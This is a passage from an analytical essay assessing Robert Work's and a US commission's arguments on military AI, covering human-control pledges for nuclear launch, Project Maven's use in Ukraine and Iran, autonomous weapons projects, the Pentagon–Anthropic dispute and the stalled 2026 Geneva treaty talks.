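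The commissioners partly conceded the point in an endnote. They wrote that leaders might automate because they trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement was unlikely to change that. They still wanted to offer one because it would draw attention to countries that behaved irresponsibly. Work had suggested in 2015 that authoritarian governments see their own people as the weak link. If he was right, a pledge would restrain those governments less than others, and they were the ones that most worried the commissioners.

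Still, the pledge was worth making because it required the United States to give up almost nothing. This may also explain why the commissioners accepted an unverifiable promise on nuclear launch but not on conventional autonomous weapons, where a ban would have required the United States to give something up.

### AI in early warning

In another endnote, the commissioners wrote that AI should assist with some parts of nuclear command, including early warning and launch detection. It could also check an alarm from a single sensor by combining data from several, which might eliminate false alarms.

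There is a good case for human control of nuclear launch. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system registered five incoming missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. But software that checked the alarm against other sensors might have reached the same conclusion, and the next officer might be less sceptical than Petrov.

But the endnote still allows Work's advising machine. In his scenario, a human in the Chinese command centre authorises the strike, so the attack could happen even if China kept the pledge the commissioners wanted. The safeguard is the human's willingness to disagree with the software, but people often trust automated systems too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". Field described a study in which pilots said they would not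 believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it without any, and afterwards they wrongly told the experimenters that there had been other evidence.

Checking sensors against each other can help establish whether anyone has launched a missile, but the software in Work's example was assessing whether the Americans *intended* to attack, which is much harder to check. The commissioners did not make this distinction in their endnote, but they recommended talks with Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis, and suggested "automated escalation tripwires" to stop machines from escalating without human intervention. The talks might have covered the danger Work described, but the tripwires would not help much, because a human would already have approved the strike.

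### What governments did

The Pentagon took the commission's first two steps in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That promise was broader than the commission's request because it covered the information that reaches the president as well as the order to launch. An automatic alarm could not reach the president without a human taking part, but that human could still pass on the software's conclusion without questioning it.

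The Pentagon also rejected the premise of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. It expected time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios and said American forces could withstand an initial attack and so did not have to launch while under attack.

The commissioners may well have influenced the promise, since they had asked for such a statement in exactly this document. But the passage does not mention the commission, and officials might have written it anyway because it confirmed existing policy. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint working paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 2023 the US Secretary of State issued a declaration urging all states to keep humans in control of the same actions.

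Members of Congress credited the commission when they tried to make the policy binding. They quoted its recommendation in the findings of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and the sponsors' announcement, which the Framingham Source carried, said the bill "follows through on their recommendation". The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, without meaningful human control. Its sponsors defined this as human control over the targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The bill is the clearest evidence of the commission's influence, but it lapsed before becoming law.

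The third step was partly achieved on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a report in Dawn. When the commissioners wrote their report, Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make such a commitment.

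In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before. One reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to join an international statement from Seoul on AI and nuclear launches. Sullivan would not say why China's position had changed. He did not think either country was about to give an AI control of its nuclear weapons, but he saw a long-term risk if they could not agree on anything in this area. He also had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would keep to the agreement.

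The White House did not mention the commission in its readout. The agreement is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the information behind it, so China promised nothing about the kind of software Work imagined in a Chinese command centre. Russia took no part, although its Perimeter system is the best-known precedent for automating a launch. If Yesin was right that the system still works, a Russian pledge would be hard to believe without an explanation of what its officers can stop.

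The following month Congress included a general principle in Section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under the section, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section's title, "sense of Congress", suggests that it states a policy rather than a prohibition. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning but leaves the final decision to humans, the same distinction the commissioners had made.

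In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger rule in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The sponsors of the 2023 bill had sought the same prohibition, which links the rule at least indirectly to the commission. The committee left out a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets, so AI could still help choose the targets of a strike ordered by a human. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban a few days earlier, and the 2023 bill would have imposed one where there was no meaningful human control.

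The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress was still debating the bill's contents at the start of December.

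## Conventional weapons and human–machine teams since 2021

Work's claims about conventional war are easier to test than the nuclear pledges, because the United States has since used a system he approved, Project Maven, in war. Maven began as software for identifying objects in drone video. In 2026 American forces used its successor, the Maven Smart System, to help find and strike targets in Iran. Much of the public evidence on how well it works comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book on Maven appeared that year. The Pentagon classifies the programme's budget and has for years kept Maven outside freedom-of-information requests.

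### From drone video to Iran

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, won Work over with a modest demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, a startup had trained a model for $120,000 to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described five analysts who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

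Work wanted the software in use by the end of 2017. Cukor's team deployed it in Somalia by the deadline, but the special operations troops there found it useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

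This gives some support to Work's case for human–machine teams. Soldiers who relied only on the software would have chased a great many false alarms, and the screeners working alone missed the person in the bushes.

Maven became much more important after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its algorithms could not handle snow or tanks at first, so the Americans gathered new images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. By May the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name that avoided implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. Kraus reported that the corps sent 70 on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its record day. The Ukrainians sometimes acted on them within seconds.

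The numbers from Iran are larger. In the interview, published on 27 March, Manson cited figures from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. American forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 7,800 in all, and she thought the total after ten days was about 6,000. Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude both contributed to this. Claude sped up the steps leading to a decision but did not pick out the targets itself.

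An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Manson a still higher figure in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. The official said computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models had raised it again to 5,000. The ten-day total from Iran works out at about 600 a day, well below that capacity, so something other than software probably limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions.

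All these figures measure speed, not how many targets the Americans had identified correctly or whether hitting them helped to win the war. Jon Bateman, the interviewer, who worked at the Pentagon when Maven began, recalled that the Pentagon had put too much faith in body counts in earlier wars. He asked Manson whether AI had made a tangible difference on the battlefield in Ukraine or Iran. She replied that hitting targets quickly is a tactical gain, but would not correct a strategic mistake like Russia's failure to assess Ukraine's will to fight.

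### What the human adds

Work forecast that a human and a machine together would outperform either alone. The target counts cannot show whether he was right, because they do not compare the team with a machine working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues, pooled the results of 106 controlled experiments on civilian tasks. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining them helped when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The experiments did not involve combat, where an enemy tries to fool the software, but they suggest that Work's forecast depends on how good the machine is. Kendall had the same worry in 2016, when he doubted how long the human advantage would last. In chess, that advantage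 has faded since the tournament that impressed Work, and programs are now far stronger than any human player.

When Maven started, its software was wrong more than half the time, so people could easily improve on its results. As the software improves, the human has to contribute something besides object recognition, such as knowledge of the wider situation or a judgement about whether an attack is lawful. There are signs that the human's role is shrinking instead. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'", which is not much like the centaur chess that Work admired. The quotation does not show whether the officer had little to correct or had stopped checking. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated".

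The time a person has to consider each target also depends on staffing. The American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to media investigations cited by the Guardian and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A human would be in the loop whether a hundred people or ten shared that work, but a hundred would have six minutes for each decision and ten would have 36 seconds.

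We can only guess what Work thinks of this. Manson's account of Work's aims covers the period when Maven began, and Work published his seven principles in April 2021, before Maven was put to serious use in the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Work said in 2019 that no Western army would use a weapon that chose its own targets without human direction or supervision. Pentagon policy did not rule out such a weapon then and still does not. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 but kept its central requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Manson reads the phrase as implying supervision rather than a human decision.

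The Pentagon has shifted money towards autonomy. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus. Much of that could buy machines that steer themselves but leave the choice of target to a person, so the total is little evidence for or against Work's claim.

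Manson uncovered two projects that are much more revealing. Goalkeeper is a drone launched from a ship. Its developers, including the Office of Naval Research, meant it to defend the ship, then tried to turn it into a weapon that goes after enemy targets. Whiplash adds weapons and autonomous software to jet skis, because the United States cannot match China's shipbuilding but makes a lot of jet skis. The Americans tried out rudimentary versions of both in support of Ukraine. One jet ski washed up in Turkey, alarming some in the Pentagon who feared it would expose the project. Goalkeeper and Whiplash appear to be the two secret systems, one aerial and one aquatic, that Manson describes as able to find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. Their purpose is to defend Taiwan.

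Neither was ready in March 2026. Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. Maven's developers had retrained its algorithms on images of Chinese vessels, and in results that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw in 2025, the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But the software was hard to fit to many kinds of drone, algorithms arrived late, and at least one company preferred its own to Maven's.

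Whether this refutes Work depends on what "without human direction" means. Planners told Manson about declaring a section of sea a war zone, giving civilian ships time to leave, and then releasing weapons that would attack whatever remained. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone used this way would be an autonomous weapon, since nobody would have selected its target or group of targets. Work could answer that the person who chose the area had directed it. His fifth and sixth principles would allow its use if the attack was lawful and someone had set limits on area and time. But under that reading, almost any weapon a commander deliberately launches is under human direction, so his 2019 assurance rules out very little.

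The Pentagon has kept less well to Work's promise of May 2017 that it would not design weapons that decide what to hit. His example at the time, a drone with a list of five permitted targets, is arguably consistent with that promise, but designing a jet ski that attacks anything inside a set area breaks it, even if nobody ever uses the weapon. Work's successors were free to change the policy, and he had hinted in 2016 that they might if a rival delegated more to machines. Manson doubts that a rival forced the change. She notes that American documents discussed AI warfare before Chinese ones did, and thinks the fear of China was "invented a little bit" to encourage the American effort.

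The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is further evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option. Anthropic was already doing classified work, and the military was using Claude in the Iran war, so the company had no general objection to helping with lethal force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He said language models were not ready for such weapons and needed more testing. The Pentagon said it could not work around such limits. According to Bateman and Manson, the talks came close to a deal and depended partly on the word "appropriate", which also appears in the directive and which Work had tried to define in 2021. By late March the dispute was in the courts. Other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

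Work's definition would probably not have settled the argument, because it allows a weapon to complete an attack without further oversight. But his fourth principle requires whoever authorises a weapon to know enough about its performance to judge whether the attack is lawful, so he would have had to take seriously Anthropic's complaint that nobody had tested the models enough.

### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

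Work called it a moral imperative to find out whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people. Most of the new evidence since then has been about targeting aids, which leave the decision to a person.

Maven's early error rate is weaker evidence against the aids than it seems. It measured the share of the software's detections that were wrong, and a person could discard those before anyone fired. It did not count the people and vehicles the software missed, and those errors matter at least as much if they involve civilians near a target. The models have also improved a great deal since.

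Maven's supporters have mostly argued from human failures. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in it, and a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said an algorithm "would never have taken that shot", and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In these cases, as in Work's example of the *Vincennes*, people certainly made errors, but it is a guess that software would have done better. The troops in Somalia who unplugged Maven would presumably have said that a machine can be worse. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say it will save lives and "don't really specify how".

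Still, the engineer's complaint is too strong. Kraus points out that software able to spot a person in the bushes can also spot a child near a target, and concludes that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

This is unclear partly because AI changes the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. If the United States really went from 100 targets a day to 5,000, the error rate would have to fall by 98 per cent just to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. Actual strikes have been far below 5,000 a day, and a faster campaign might also be shorter. But Work wanted machines to make war both faster and less deadly for bystanders, and the first aim can easily undermine the second. Bateman thought this had already happened in Gaza, where he said AI let Israel strike more targets than its military could responsibly process.

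There is much less evidence about weapons that select their own targets. In one American test, a boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it out to sea. It turned, capsized the towing boat and headed for the captain, who was in the water. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. A single accident in a trial is not enough to establish an error rate, and trials are meant to find such faults. Manson's sources expected commanders to tolerate more mistakes in the Western Pacific than in a city, because fewer civilians would be nearby, so a weapon that was acceptable at sea might be unacceptable on land.

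A test of Work's hypothesis would compare people and autonomous weapons on the same kinds of target in the same conditions, and count the civilians and friendly troops that each attacked by mistake. For Maven, it would also compare how many strikes investigators later judged wrong with and without the software. The Pentagon may have some of this data. Work argued for finding out whether the machines were safer, but outsiders cannot tell whether his hypothesis is right while the results stay secret.

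### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Work and his fellow commissioners opposed a ban partly because they expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. That expectation is untested because no treaty exists. The CCW's members had a chance to start negotiating one in November 2026.

They had prepared for it for three years. In 2023 they told an expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported using that work as the basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to draft a protocol within a year. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations.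 The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

A vote in New York does not bind the CCW, which needs consensus. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and raised objections until the last. Løvold (2026) describes the final night's bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority first proposed a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions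 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

States at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the United States also opposed binding rules, and Løvold blamed both countries for weakening the text. However, diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, so several of America's closest allies were not about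 to join a treaty without the United States, as the commissioners had feared they might.

China did not vote against the October resolution and was among the countries expressing support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report. That falls well short of accepting limits, since China had earlier favoured a ban only on use, and being willing to talk commits it to little when Russia is certain to object. But the commissioners had treated Russia and China as a pair, and in Geneva the US position was closer to Russia's than China's was.

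Russia's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it would sign a treaty and ignore it. A government that expected to cheat freely would have had little reason to spend a night fighting over the word "negotiate". Perhaps Russia thought that even an unverifiable treaty would hurt its reputation or bring pressure to explain its weapons. It may just have wanted to avoid a precedent, or its delegates may have lacked instructions, as others at the conference heard. None of this refutes the commissioners' argument about verification.

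The campaigners' forecast that a treaty was inevitable has not come true either. Fourteen years after the campaign began, governments have not agreed to negotiate one, and the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations is about to pass. The campaign did win over most of the world's governments, which Work's 2019 attack on it gave little reason to expect. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states could negotiate this one within 15 months. Løvold wants the willing states to negotiate it outside the CCW, so that Russia and the United States could not veto it. Neither country would be likely to sign the resulting treaty, which would not bind them unless they joined.
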